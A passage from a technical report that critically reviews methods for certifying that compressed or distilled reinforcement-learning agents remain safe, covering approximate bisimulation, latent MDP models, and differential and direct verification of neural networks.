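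Sampling actions smooths out the jump. With two actions, softmax picks "fast" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z is the difference between the scores and T is a setting called the temperature. The slope is at most 1/(4T), so a Lipschitz constant exists, but it grows without limit as T approaches 0 and the policy approaches always taking the top choice. The bound also needs a Lipschitz constant for z, which comes from the network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid one, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, and the true value may be far lower.

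A more robust approach is to allow both actions in any cell where the network might pick either. The finite model becomes an MDP, and its highest probability of reaching an unsafe state, plus the usual error εK, is an upper bound on the real agent's probability. If quantisation moves the boundary slightly but it stays within the same cells, the MDP doesn't change, so one calculation covers both the original and compressed agents without any bisimulation between them. The bound is looser, however, and the method requires establishing which actions each network can pick anywhere in a cell, not just at its representative point.

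### Abstracting one part at a time

Large systems often consist of loosely connected parts, and a grid for each part is much smaller than a grid for the whole. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid the exponential growth. It relates each noisy part to a version without noise, relates that version to a finite grid, and then connects the grids. The errors from these steps add up to an error bound for the whole system.

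The method relies on strong assumptions. Noise must be bounded and independent from step to step. Each part must be *incrementally stable*, meaning that if two copies start in different states and receive the same inputs, the expected distance between them shrinks, up to a constant that accounts for the noise. The parts must also influence each other weakly enough that errors don't build up. Saharsh and colleagues' sharper bound on the effect of noise also requires the noise-free dynamics to be affine (linear plus a constant) and contracting.

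Heat flow in buildings fits these assumptions well. In a model of ten rooms with two heaters, the initial difference between two copies of a room shrinks by a factor of 0.947 per step. With six temperature intervals per room, building the abstraction took 1.62 seconds part by part and 343 seconds all at once. With two intervals per room, building it part by part was slower, at 1.41 seconds against 0.18. For rooms arranged in a ring, the part-by-part method handled 14 rooms in 36 seconds, while the all-at-once method failed beyond ten. These timings come from coarse grids, whereas the study of the error used 190 intervals per room, which would make about 6 × 10²² cells for the whole building.

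The guarantee also differs in kind from a PCTL bound, because Saharsh and colleagues say that it covers the mean temperature and not probabilistic safety. A room that is at 17 degrees half the time and at 23 the other half has a mean of 20, which is inside their safe range of 18 to 21.8 degrees, but the room is never in that range. The error bound does imply a bound on probability, but a weak one. For one room, the expected distance between the noisy and noise-free temperatures is at most 0.498 degrees, so by Markov's inequality, the chance that they differ by more than 1.9 degrees (half the width of the safe range) is at most 26% at any given time.

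Many agents don't meet the stability assumption. Two delivery robots that start a metre apart and receive the same commands stay a metre apart, so the distance never shrinks. A neural policy that chooses the commands may bring the robots together, or may send them down different corridors if a decision boundary lies between them. A single network that reads every sensor also connects each part of the system to all the others, so no loosely connected parts remain to abstract separately.

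## Distilled policies with learned finite models

Most cells in a uniform grid cover states that the agent never visits. LunarLander, a standard test task in which an agent lands a small spacecraft, has eight state variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals would give 10¹⁶ cells. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) instead used 16,384 latent states that neural networks learned from an agent's runs. The same training produced a distilled policy that acts on the latent states, and a theorem relates the latent model to the real environment through bisimulation.

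Delgrange and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as variational MDPs. It is probably the closest thing to a bisimulation certificate for a distilled neural policy.

### From the original policy to a model-checked copy

The engineer doesn't need a description of the environment, only a way to run agents in it and read off the labels. The method has five steps:

1. Run the original policy π in the real environment and record its transitions.
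2. Use them to train a latent model, a map φ from real states to latent states, a distilled policy π̄ that picks a latent action in each latent state, and a map ψ from latent actions to real ones.
3. Run π̄ in the real environment and measure how badly the latent model predicts the next latent state.
4. Compute the probability of the safety property for π̄ in the latent model, which is now a finite Markov chain.
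5. Use the measured error to bound how far the real probability can be from the computed one.

The distilled agent is simpler than the original because its policy distinguishes fewer situations, but it is not necessarily smaller. To act in the real environment, it has to pass every state through φ, which is itself a neural network. For MountainCar, a task about driving a weak car up a hill, the networks had two hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

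The training uses an autoencoder, in which one network encodes each real state as a string of bits and another tries to reconstruct the state from the bits. The variational version tended to collapse and give nearly every state the same code. A collapsed latent model is easy to predict, so its prediction error can be close to zero, but a policy that receives the same code everywhere can't adapt its actions to the state. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this with extra penalty terms and by replaying rare or badly encoded transitions more often.

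The variational version also predicted each bit of the next code independently. If half the moves from some state lead to the goal and the other half to an unsafe state, independent bits assign a probability of 1/4 to a next state that is both "goal" and "unsafe". The 2023 version predicts each bit from the ones before it, and it trains on Wasserstein distances taken from the theory instead of on a substitute. It didn't collapse in any of the five test tasks and distilled policies up to ten times faster.

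A distilled policy also makes mistakes, which can take it to states that the original never visits and for which there is no training data. For some tasks, Delgrange and colleagues therefore let the distilled policy make half of the decisions at the start of data collection and reduced this share to zero during training.

### The bound and its assumptions

Let P(s, ā) be the distribution of the next real state after latent action ā in state s, and φP(s, ā) the distribution of that state's code. Let P̄ be the latent model's own prediction. The *transition loss* is the average mismatch between the two:

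L = average of TV(φP(s, ā), P̄(φ(s), ā)),

taken over the states and actions that occur when π̄ runs in the real environment. It is called a local loss because it covers only the states that the policy visits.

Local losses come from DeepMDPs, a kind of latent model that Carles Gelada and colleagues proposed in 2019. Their bound on the bisimulation distance needed the worst loss over all states, which is often infeasible to measure, and their training method assumed a deterministic environment. Delgrange and colleagues removed both restrictions. They prove that the discounted bisimulation distance d between a real state and its latent state satisfies

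average of d(s, φ(s)) ≤ γL / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. The same bound holds for the difference in the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, or of reaching a goal while avoiding danger.

To prove the bound, let D be the average distance between a real state and its latent state. The two states have the same labels, so their distance is γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. By the triangle inequality, this Wasserstein distance is at most the sum of two terms. The first, from the real next state to its latent state, is at most D on average because the next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one. The second, from that latent state to the latent model's prediction, is at most L on average because no distance exceeds 1. Therefore D ≤ γ(D + L), which rearranges to the bound.

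The argument holds only if φ preserves labels. The method ensures this by copying the labels into reserved bits of the code, so it requires an existing rule for labeling real states.

It also requires the process to be ergodic, meaning that it settles into one long-run pattern whatever its starting state. A robot that stays crashed forever would violate this, so Delgrange and colleagues add a reset state from which a new episode begins. But an ergodic process eventually reaches every reachable state, so if a crash is possible, the formula P≤0.01 [ F unsafe ] is certain to fail. The useful property is "unsafe before the next reset", which they check for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

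Finally, the theorem gives no guarantee for undiscounted probabilities, because the factor γ/(1 − γ) in its bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

### Averages and individual states

A small average distance allows large errors in states that the agent rarely visits. For two real states s and t with the same code, Delgrange and colleagues give a separate bound:

d(s, t) ≤ γL/(1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)),

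where ξ(s) is the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends in s. If it visits each of the two states once in 10,000 steps, the average bound grows by a factor of 20,000. In a continuous environment, ξ(s) is zero for almost every individual state and the bound is infinite. The 2023 paper describes the inequality as a guarantee that all states with the same code behave alike, but it only has content for states that the agent visits with positive probability.

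For continuous states, Markov's inequality gives a more usable bound. If the average distance is at most 0.001, the agent spends at most 1% of its time in states whose distance from their latent state is 0.1 or more. The bound doesn't identify those states, so they could include the corridor with a person in it.

A start state is easier to handle, because the agent returns to it after every reset. If the agent spends 2% of its time there, the bound for that state is 50 times the average one.

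### Estimating the loss

Nobody can compute L exactly for an unknown environment. Delgrange and colleagues estimate it from a run of T steps by averaging

1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), ā),

the probability that the latent model gave to latent states other than the one that actually came next. Their lemma states that this average is within ε of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

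T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

For the values used in the experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, the formula requires about 33,400 steps. The bound multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 in the loss therefore becomes an error of 0.99 in a bound on a quantity that never exceeds 1. Reducing the error in the bound to 0.01 requires about 330 million steps by the same formula.

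The lemma also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, but successive steps of one run aren't independent. The proof in the appendix treats each transition as an independent draw "in the limit" because the process is ergodic. Ergodicity makes the average converge eventually, but it doesn't determine how fast.

Suppose a robot works in two buildings and switches between them with probability 1/100,000 at each step. The latent model has a loss of 0 in one building and 0.2 in the other, so the true loss is 0.1. In a run of 33,400 steps, the robot has a 72% chance of never switching. The estimate is then close to either 0 or 0.2, an error of about 0.1, although the lemma puts the probability of an error above 0.01 at no more than 0.5%.

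An engineer can repair this by treating whole episodes as the samples, since episodes that start from fresh resets are independent. The coupling argument from the section on approximate matches then also applies, so over n steps from the start state, the difference in probability is at most the sum of the average mismatches at each step. This bound needs neither discounting nor the factor 1/ξ(s). But the sample size now counts episodes instead of steps, so the experiment needs more steps in total.

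### When the estimate is too high

The estimated loss can also overstate the true loss. Suppose an environment moves to one of two latent states with probability 1/2 each, and the latent model predicts exactly this. The true loss is 0, but the estimate approaches 0.5 because, whichever state comes next, the model gave probability 1/2 to the other. Delgrange and colleagues note that the true loss will often be lower than the estimate for this reason.

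This gap disappears in a deterministic environment, because the next latent state is certain and both quantities equal the probability that the model assigns to the other latent states. The standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Pendulum (swinging up and holding a single link) are deterministic between resets, so most of the loss measured in them probably reflects real model error.

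It comes from the coarseness of the codes. Suppose that a cart rolls at constant speed and takes ten steps to cross the region covered by one latent state. The latent state does not record where in the region the cart is, so the model's best prediction is that the cart leaves with probability 0.1 at each step. This prediction is off by 0.1 on nine of the steps and by 0.9 on the tenth, so the average loss is 0.18.

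### The measured losses

The 2023 paper reports results for five tasks with γ = 0.99. In CartPole, "failure" means that the pole or cart reaches an unsafe position. In MountainCar and Acrobot, it means that the agent doesn't reach its goal before the episode ends. In LunarLander, it means that the agent doesn't land safely, and in Pendulum, it means that the episode ends with the link outside the safe region. The bound in the fourth column is 99 times the loss.

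| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Bound on the difference | Discounted failure probability in the latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so none of these bounds rules anything out. The latent model gives MountainCar a failure probability of 0, but the theorem allows the real probability to be 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the loss is below about 0.0101. A bound of 0.05 requires a loss of about 0.0005, 260 times smaller than the best result in the table. To reach that loss with the published estimator, the latent model must assign the next latent state an average probability of at least 0.9995, even if the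 environment is random.

The bound can exceed 1 because it adds up the chances of a misprediction at every step, although only the first misprediction in a run matters. If the chance of a misprediction is the same in every state, counting only the first lowers the LunarLander bound from 13 to 0.93 and leaves the other four bounds even closer to 1.

The losses in the 2021 experiments were similar, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these values themselves bound the average bisimulation distance. By their theorem, that would be true only if γ is at most 0.5, because γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 1 for larger γ.

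The discounted failure probabilities are also hard to interpret. An agent that misses its goal fails only when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts as 0.0066. If every episode lasted 500 steps, Acrobot's value of 0.002 would mean that about a third of the episodes failed.

The latent models may still be good. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted return that the distilled policy earned in the real environment with the return computed in the latent model. The two differed by 0.04 in LunarLander and by 2.2 to 4.3 in the other tasks. With rewards scaled as the theory requires, returns can range from −50 to 50, so the agreement is fairly close. But this comparison tests only the average return and doesn't bound the probability of failure.

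A change to the proof could give a tighter certificate for a single property. The proof counts each wrong prediction of the latent state as an error of 1, even if the predicted and actual states have almost the same failure probability. Model checking has already computed those probabilities, so an engineer could use the difference between them instead. If they differed by 0.004 on average when LunarLander's model was wrong, the bound would be about 0.05 instead of 13. The published figures don't include this difference, but it would be easy to measure.

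### The original policy is outside the certificate

Even a tight bound would not cover the original policy, because it would relate the distilled policy in the real environment to the same policy in the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the distilled policy. They explain that the original policy chooses its actions from real states, which the latent model doesn't contain, so nobody can run it there without also running the real environment.

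Training brings the two policies closer together because one term of the 2023 objective penalises the distance between the original policy's long-run behaviour, translated into latent states, and the distilled policy's long-run behaviour in the latent model. The evidence that this works is the average return over 30 episodes, where the distilled policies matched and sometimes beat the originals.

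Equal returns don't imply equal safety. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for docking and loses 1 point per minute. The original robot drives slowly and always docks after five minutes, for a return of 5. The distilled robot drives fast, and after two minutes it has either docked, with probability 0.7, or crashed, with probability 0.3. Its average return is also 5 (0.7 · 8 − 0.3 · 2).

Comparing action probabilities wouldn't measure how similarly the two policies behave either. In LunarLander, the original policy samples engine settings from a continuous range, while the distilled policy chooses among three latent actions, and ψ maps each one to a single setting in a given latent state. So the total variation between the two policies is 1 in every state, however similarly they fly the lander.

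A certificate that does compare the agents could use two finite models. An engineer would learn one finite chain for the original agent and one for the distilled agent, estimate the loss of each, and compute the bisimulation distance between the two chains. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the agents is at most the distance between the chains plus each agent's distance from its own chain. Each estimated loss is still multiplied by 99 in this bound, so the approach needs two very accurate latent models instead of one.

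For many purposes, though, the comparison with the original is unnecessary. If the distilled agent is the one deployed, a direct bound on its failure probability is enough, regardless of how the original behaved. The method is meant to provide such a bound, and it would be useful even for an agent that had no teacher.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) take this step in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They train latent policies directly, without distillation, by alternating between improving the policy and improving the latent model. The agent has to cross a large grid while avoiding moving obstacles. They divide the grid into rooms, train a policy for leaving each room by each exit, and use the success probabilities from the latent models to plan a route. Standard deep reinforcement learning failed to find a policy that reached the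 target, while the combined controller reached it with high probability, close to the models' prediction.

Short tasks also make the bound easier to satisfy because they allow heavier discounting. With γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 instead of 99, and a loss of 0.0056 is enough for a bound of 0.05. The errors from successive rooms still add up over the whole route.

### Changing the policy afterwards

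A team that distils a policy may later quantise it. The certificate doesn't carry over to the quantised version, because the loss is an average over the states and actions of the earlier policy. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, study how far a policy can move before a learned model of its environment stops being reliable. (SPI stands for safe policy improvement.)

The paper describes two ways this can go wrong. In one, the old policy almost never enters some region, so the model's errors there barely affect the loss. In the paper's example, the model gives a state in such a region a reward of 20 when the true reward is negative, and a policy optimised in the model heads straight for that state.

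The other problem, which resembles the merged aisles in the section on finite systems, is that two states can be almost equivalent under the old policy but very different under a new one. Suppose that the agent reaches state s with probability 0.99 and state t with probability 0.01, and that both have the same code. The old policy nearly always takes the same harmless action in both, so merging them seems justified. A second action gains 2 points in s but loses 200 in t. An agent that has tried it only in s may switch to it in both states, and its average return is then 0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 200 = −0.02.

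The remedy is to limit how much each update changes the policy. In every state, the new policy must allow exactly the same actions as the old one, and each allowed action's new probability divided by its old probability must lie between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. For finite environments, Delgrange and colleagues prove that if each update is the best one within this limit, the expected return never falls and converges to the optimum. They also prove that if a learned model's transition and reward losses are small and the new policy stays within the limit, the model remains accurate for that policy and the codes still distinguish states with clearly different values.

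*Deep SPI* extends the earlier guarantees from one policy to a neighbourhood of policies. A compressed agent could in principle satisfy the same condition relative to its original. The condition implies that the total variation between the two policies is at most (C − 1)/2 in every state, so the n-step bound from the section on approximate matches applies. PPO, a popular training algorithm to which the paper connects its theory, commonly uses the equivalent of C = 1.2. This allows a total variation of 0.1, which makes the bound practically 1 over 100 steps. Keeping the bound below 0.01 over 100 steps requires a C of about 1.0002. An agent that always takes its top-scoring action can't meet the condition if the original sampled its actions, because it never takes the other actions.

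In "safe policy improvement", "safe" means that the new policy's return is not substantially worse than the old one's, which is narrower than the safety properties in this report. The experiments accordingly measure game scores, not the probability of reaching an unsafe state. On 57 Atari games, the *Deep SPI* algorithm matched or exceeded the performance of PPO and DeepMDPs.

### Bisimulation as a training signal

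Much of the work on bisimulation in reinforcement learning trains an encoder to give similar codes to states with similar consequences. The aim is to help the agent learn faster or ignore irrelevant details, such as the background of a camera image, rather than to produce certificates. Delgrange and colleagues place DeepMDPs and several later methods in this group, and note that DeepMDPs lack a verifiable confidence measure.

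A loss that is small on the training data may be large elsewhere. Many of these methods also compare rewards instead of labels. If the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from a clear path, two states can be equivalent for training and still differ in a safety property.

*Deep SPI* falls between the two groups. It trains the encoder with prediction losses and proves what small losses would imply, but only for expected return. To get a safety certificate from any such encoder, an engineer would have to stop training it, add the safety labels to its codes, fit a finite latent model and measure the transition loss on new episodes of the agent to be deployed.

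## Comparing two networks, or verifying the compressed one directly

The methods so far compare what two agents do in an environment. After compression, the engineer also has both networks' weights and can compare them. If both networks choose the same action in every state that the original agent can reach, the two induced chains are identical, regardless of how the states are labelled.

### Bisimulation between neurons

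Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, defines a bisimulation that merges neurons instead of states. Each neuron in a standard feedforward network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. (The most common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero.) Two neurons in the same layer can be in the same class if they have:

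1. the same activation function
2. the same bias
3. the same total incoming weight from each class of the previous layer.

The third condition resembles the one on P(s, C), but it sums the weights entering a neuron rather than the probabilities leaving a state. Suppose two neurons always have equal outputs. In the next layer, one neuron has weights 1 and 3 on those outputs, and another has weights 2 and 2. Both receive four times the common output, so they can merge too, and the merged neuron has a single incoming weight of 4. As long as no input or output neurons are merged, the smaller network computes exactly the same function as the original. Partition refinement finds the smallest network that this kind of merging can produce.

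This compression method comes with its own proof, but Prabhakar notes that many networks have few neurons that match exactly. The approximate version lets biases and total weights differ by up to δ, so there may be no single best way to merge neurons. If three neurons have incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and δ is 0.2, the middle one can merge with either of the others, but all three can't merge together.

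The error bound for the approximate version is

b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1),

where k is the number of layers, b is proportional to δ, and a (for ReLU) is the number of neurons per layer times the largest weight. With seven layers of 50 neurons and a largest weight of 0.5, the bound is about 16 billion times b. It also assumes that a layer's values are at most a constant times the size of the input. Biases can violate this because they produce nonzero values even from a zero input, so most networks would need an extra term. The paper has no experiments, and the bound covers only a network and its own merged version, not a separately trained student.

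### The largest difference between two outputs

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, compare any two feedforward networks f and f′ that have the same inputs and outputs. Their "approximate bisimulation error" is

ε = max ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ over all inputs x in a region X.

Despite the name, this definition has no transitions, labels or probabilities. It compares single decisions.

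The method computes ε by building one merged network. This network feeds the same input to both original networks, pads the shallower one with layers that pass values on unchanged, and subtracts the outputs in a final layer. Reachability analysis then computes a set that contains every output the merged network can produce from X. The largest element of this set is an upper bound on the true difference.

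Xiang and Shao tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, replace a 2 GB lookup table and together take up less than 3 MB. They compressed 27 of the networks to two layers of 10 neurons and checked one safety property of the outputs. If the small network's outputs stay more than ε away from the unsafe ones, the large network also satisfies the property.

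| Result for the original network | Networks | ε | Time to check the originals | Time to check the small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and the small network proves it | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s | 7.2 s |
| Safe, but the small network can't prove it | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4.2 s |
| Unsafe | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s | 1.7 s |

Xiang and Shao call the time saving significant, but the nine networks in the last two rows still need a full check and account for most of the time. Including those checks, the total falls only from 2,238 to about 1,805 seconds. The times also don't seem to include computing ε, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the whole original.

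The experiment uses a small network to verify a large one. Verifying a compressed agent means using the large original to verify the small network, which works equally well because ε is symmetric. If the original's outputs stay more than ε away from the unsafe ones, the compressed network's outputs are safe.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The merged network gives loose bounds because the analysis treats its two halves as unrelated. Suppose that a neuron's value ranges from 0 to 1 in both networks. Subtracting one range from the other gives a difference of −1 to 1, even if the networks are identical. *Differential verification* avoids this by computing the difference at each layer from the difference at the previous one. For a layer with weights W in the original and W′ in the compressed network, the difference before the activation function is

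(W − W′) · x + W′ · d + (difference in biases),

where x is the original's previous layer and d is the difference accumulated so far. If compression changed the weights only slightly, every term is small. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates this with two copies of one network, for which the method proves that the difference is exactly zero.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool built on this idea. Its median speedup over α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, was more than 300-fold on pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The worst case remains hard, since deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete.

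An agent that always takes its top-scoring action needs a different property: both networks must rank the same action first. Teuber and colleagues prove that verifying this is also coNP-complete, and show that tracking differences between the networks doesn't help. A small difference in scores guarantees the same top action only if that action is far enough ahead in one network, and establishing that lead means analysing that network's own scores. They propose requiring agreement only where that network is confident. For this property, VeryDiff certified 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN.

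*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement by counting two networks as similar if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the input region, measured by volume. It handles pruning by replacing the removed neurons with ones that always output zero, and it estimates γ with Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account. In a toy example with one input, Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores variance, guarantees similarity on 13.9% of the region, while Bernstein's guarantees it on 23.6%. Both figures are conservative, since the example's linear bounds imply 77.8%.

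The larger problem for agents is that volume doesn't measure where the agent goes. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and a box that spans half the range of each input fills only 3% of the volume. With γ = 0.95, two networks could disagree everywhere in this box, and an agent might never leave it.

Researchers are also using equivalence checkers for other purposes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pairs a model with a reduced circuit extracted from it and bounds the difference between their outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a standard refinement technique that splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves that small transformer circuits match simple programs, but states that its proofs cover exact arithmetic, not floating-point execution. This is a serious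 limitation for quantised agents, because rounding is the change the engineer wants to check.

### From outputs to temporal properties

A proof that the two networks' scores for each action differ by at most ε everywhere in X doesn't by itself bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps.

The region X has to contain every state the original agent can reach. Those states are enough if the two networks always choose the same action in X, because the compressed agent then never leaves X either. But many checkers work on small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, which together rarely cover everything an agent may encounter.

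If each score changes by at most ε, the top action is guaranteed to stay the same only if its score leads by more than 2ε. For the ACAS Xu network with ε = 0.1838, that lead is about 0.37. The lead shrinks to zero at a decision boundary, so unless ε is zero, the bound can't rule out a disagreement between the two networks on inputs close to the boundary.

Agents that sample their actions don't need this margin. With softmax at temperature 1, changing each score by at most ε changes the action distribution by at most ε/2 in total variation. To guarantee that the failure probabilities differ by less than 0.01 over 100 steps, the coupling bound requires a total variation of about 0.0001 per step, so ε must be about 0.0002. The smallest error in the ACAS Xu table is more than six times that.

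Finally, the engineer usually needs a model of the environment. Without one, it is hard to determine which states are reachable or what a disagreement inside the band would lead to. The model lets the engineer leave the choice of action open inside the band and compute the worst case, as with grid cells that contain a decision boundary.

Continuous actions make the model even more important. Suppose that a small difference in steering moves the compressed robot 1 mm off the original's path at each step, and that any existing gap between them is multiplied by λ per step. After 100 steps, the gap is at most

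1 mm · (λ¹⁰⁰ − 1) / (λ − 1).

This is 10 mm if λ is 0.9 but about 138 metres if λ is 1.1, even though the bound on the networks' outputs is the same.

### Learning a quotient and checking it with a solver

Another approach keeps the environment in the comparison from the start. It guesses a finite quotient of the whole system and asks a solver whether the guess is right. Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer (2024), in *Bisimulation Learning*, do this for deterministic systems whose states are lists of integers. The quotient is a decision tree that sorts states into classes by linear tests, and the tests at the top of the tree separate states with different labels. The method then runs a loop:

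1. A learner chooses the remaining tests so that the tree satisfies the conditions for a bisimulation on a few sample states.
2. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints have a solution, searches the entire state space for a state that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the loop repeats. If there is none, the tree is a valid bisimulation.
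4. If no choice of tests fits the samples, the tree gets another layer.

Each class also has a ranking function, which assigns a natural number to every state. If the quotient has a move from class c to class d, every state in c must either move to d at once or stay in c with a lower rank. Ranks can't fall forever, so the system must eventually reach d. Unlike partition refinement, this method doesn't have to list the states. For a program that repeatedly subtracts the smaller of two integers from the larger until they are equal, it reduces infinitely many states to three classes: finished, certain to finish, and certain to run forever.

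For the largest correct version of a clock-synchronisation protocol, with 250 million states, learning the quotient took 1.6 seconds on average. The model checker nuXmv took 193 seconds to verify one safety property and reached the 500-second time limit on another. The same learned quotient could be used to check both. With 250 states, nuXmv was faster, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 0.3.

*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) extends the loop to systems where a state can have several possible successors, up to a fixed number. The solver searches for a pair of states in the same class that fail to match each other's moves. This approach outperformed T2, the only other tool for the most general class of problems tested. The method can't always succeed, because some systems have no finite quotient of this kind.

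Both versions ignore probabilities and consider only whether a transition is possible. The slow and fast delivery robots are therefore bisimilar, since either one can dock or crash. Such a quotient can prove that a crash never happens, but not that the probability of a crash is at most 0.01. Like weak bisimulation, both versions fail to preserve step-bounded safety.

None of the benchmarks contains a neural network. A solver can represent a ReLU network exactly, but each neuron adds a case distinction, so the second step of the loop would become much slower. If it remained feasible for a deterministic system, the method would suit compression well. The engineer could learn a quotient for the original agent, keep the tree and the ranking functions, and run only the solver on the compressed agent. If the solver found no violation, both agents would have the same quotient. Otherwise, it would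 return a state where the compressed agent breaks the conditions.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts finite controllers from trained neural ones. Its proof of exact equivalence holds for inputs of any length but covers only the extracted controllers. Extending the result to the neural controllers takes further assumptions, which finite experiments can't establish.

### Verifying the compressed agent itself

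One objection is that there is no need to compare the agents at all. The compressed network is the one that will run, and because it is smaller, it should be easier to verify than the original, and easier still than both together. In a finite MDP, this objection seems decisive for any single property, because the engineer can build the compressed agent's chain and compute the property's probability directly, as Gross and Spieker did for pruned networks.

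For larger problems, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides direct methods by how far ahead they check. *Step-wise* methods check whether the network can choose an unsafe action anywhere in a region of inputs, for example whether a robot ever drives forward when an obstacle is ahead. Exact solvers either prove that it can't or return a counterexample, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU neurons. Bound propagation is faster. It passes the whole region through the network layer by layer and splits the region wherever the resulting bounds are too loose. These methods need no model of the environment, but they don't show where a sequence of individually acceptable actions leads.

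*Multi-step* methods include the environment. Some compute, step by step, an overestimate of the states the agent can reach, which grows looser with each step. Others look for a barrier function, which assigns a number to each state in a way that proves the agent can't cross from safe states to unsafe ones. A barrier can cover an unlimited horizon, but someone has to find it, and if it is itself a neural network, it needs its own verification.

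A third group maps all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions. Exact methods quickly become impractical, so newer tools find only part of the unsafe region. The table gives the running time of three methods and the share of the unsafe region each found.

| Task | Exact method | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (vertical collision avoidance) | 6,352 s, 100% | 12.8 s, 90.8% | 0.3 s, 90.5% |
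| CartPole | not reported | 32 s, 75.5% | 4.5 s, 76.8% |
| LunarLander | not reported | 85 s, 75.1% | 59 s, 75.6% |
| Dubin's rejoin (formation flying) | not reported | 656 s, 78.7% | 66 s, 90.1% |

PREMAP's regions contain only unsafe inputs, while RF-ProVe's have an error of up to 0.3%.

These are small problems. The survey's benchmarks use fully connected ReLU networks, and an ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden neurons. Multi-step methods have no comparable table, and Marzari and colleagues say the field lacks standard benchmarks for them. They also don't give a typical number of steps, but they call scalability the dominant bottleneck. Transformers are harder still because many of the tools assume the network is piecewise linear, and attention isn't.

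The number of episodes needed for statistical testing does not depend on network size. If an agent completes 459 independent episodes without a failure, the engineer can be 99% confident that its failure probability is below 1%. A bound of 0.01% takes about 46,000 episodes. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds such tests into training. Its method gradually enlarges the region of operation and returns a controller and the region where the tests support its safety. The tests run in a simulator, so the result depends on how well the simulator matches the real robot.

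### When a comparison is worth the effort

Direct verification is usually the better choice for a short list of written requirements. Its result applies to the deployed agent even if the original is unsafe or no original exists.

Comparison becomes more attractive if someone has already done the lengthy work of verifying the original. The speedups from differential verification suggest that proving two networks similar can take much less computation than analysing the compressed one from scratch, at least when the weights have changed little. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes an intermediate route and reuses parts of the original's proof to verify the compressed network. Many of these parts remained valid after quantisation, but pruning disturbed the network's internal structure more and made the search more computationally demanding. The method's overall speed was disappointing, which the paper attributes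 largely to the conventional solver it used.

Comparing the two networks is also useful when there are many properties to check. Checking one property on the 27 original ACAS Xu networks took 37 minutes, and each additional property would need another run, whereas a single equivalence result can cover all the properties.

The strongest argument for comparing the two networks is that it can cover requirements nobody has written yet. A compressed agent can pass every listed check and still behave differently from the original in a way people care about. Direct verification can't check a formula that hasn't been written, but if the two networks choose the same actions in every reachable state, that formula has the same truth value for both agents.

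*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) criticises both approaches when they verify an agent only after training. If the agent keeps learning or its environment changes, the certificate soon describes an outdated agent or environment. Delgrange proposes updating the model, its error estimate and the verification result while the agent learns. The proposal is a research agenda rather than a working method, but any team that recompresses its agent after every update faces this problem.

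Equivalence also preserves the original's faults. Three of the 27 ACAS Xu networks violate the safety property, and a perfect compressed copy of any of them would violate it too. Conversely, an equivalence check would reject a compressed robot controller that drives slowly where the original drove fast, even though it crashes only a tenth as often.

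## Agents with memory, including language-model agents

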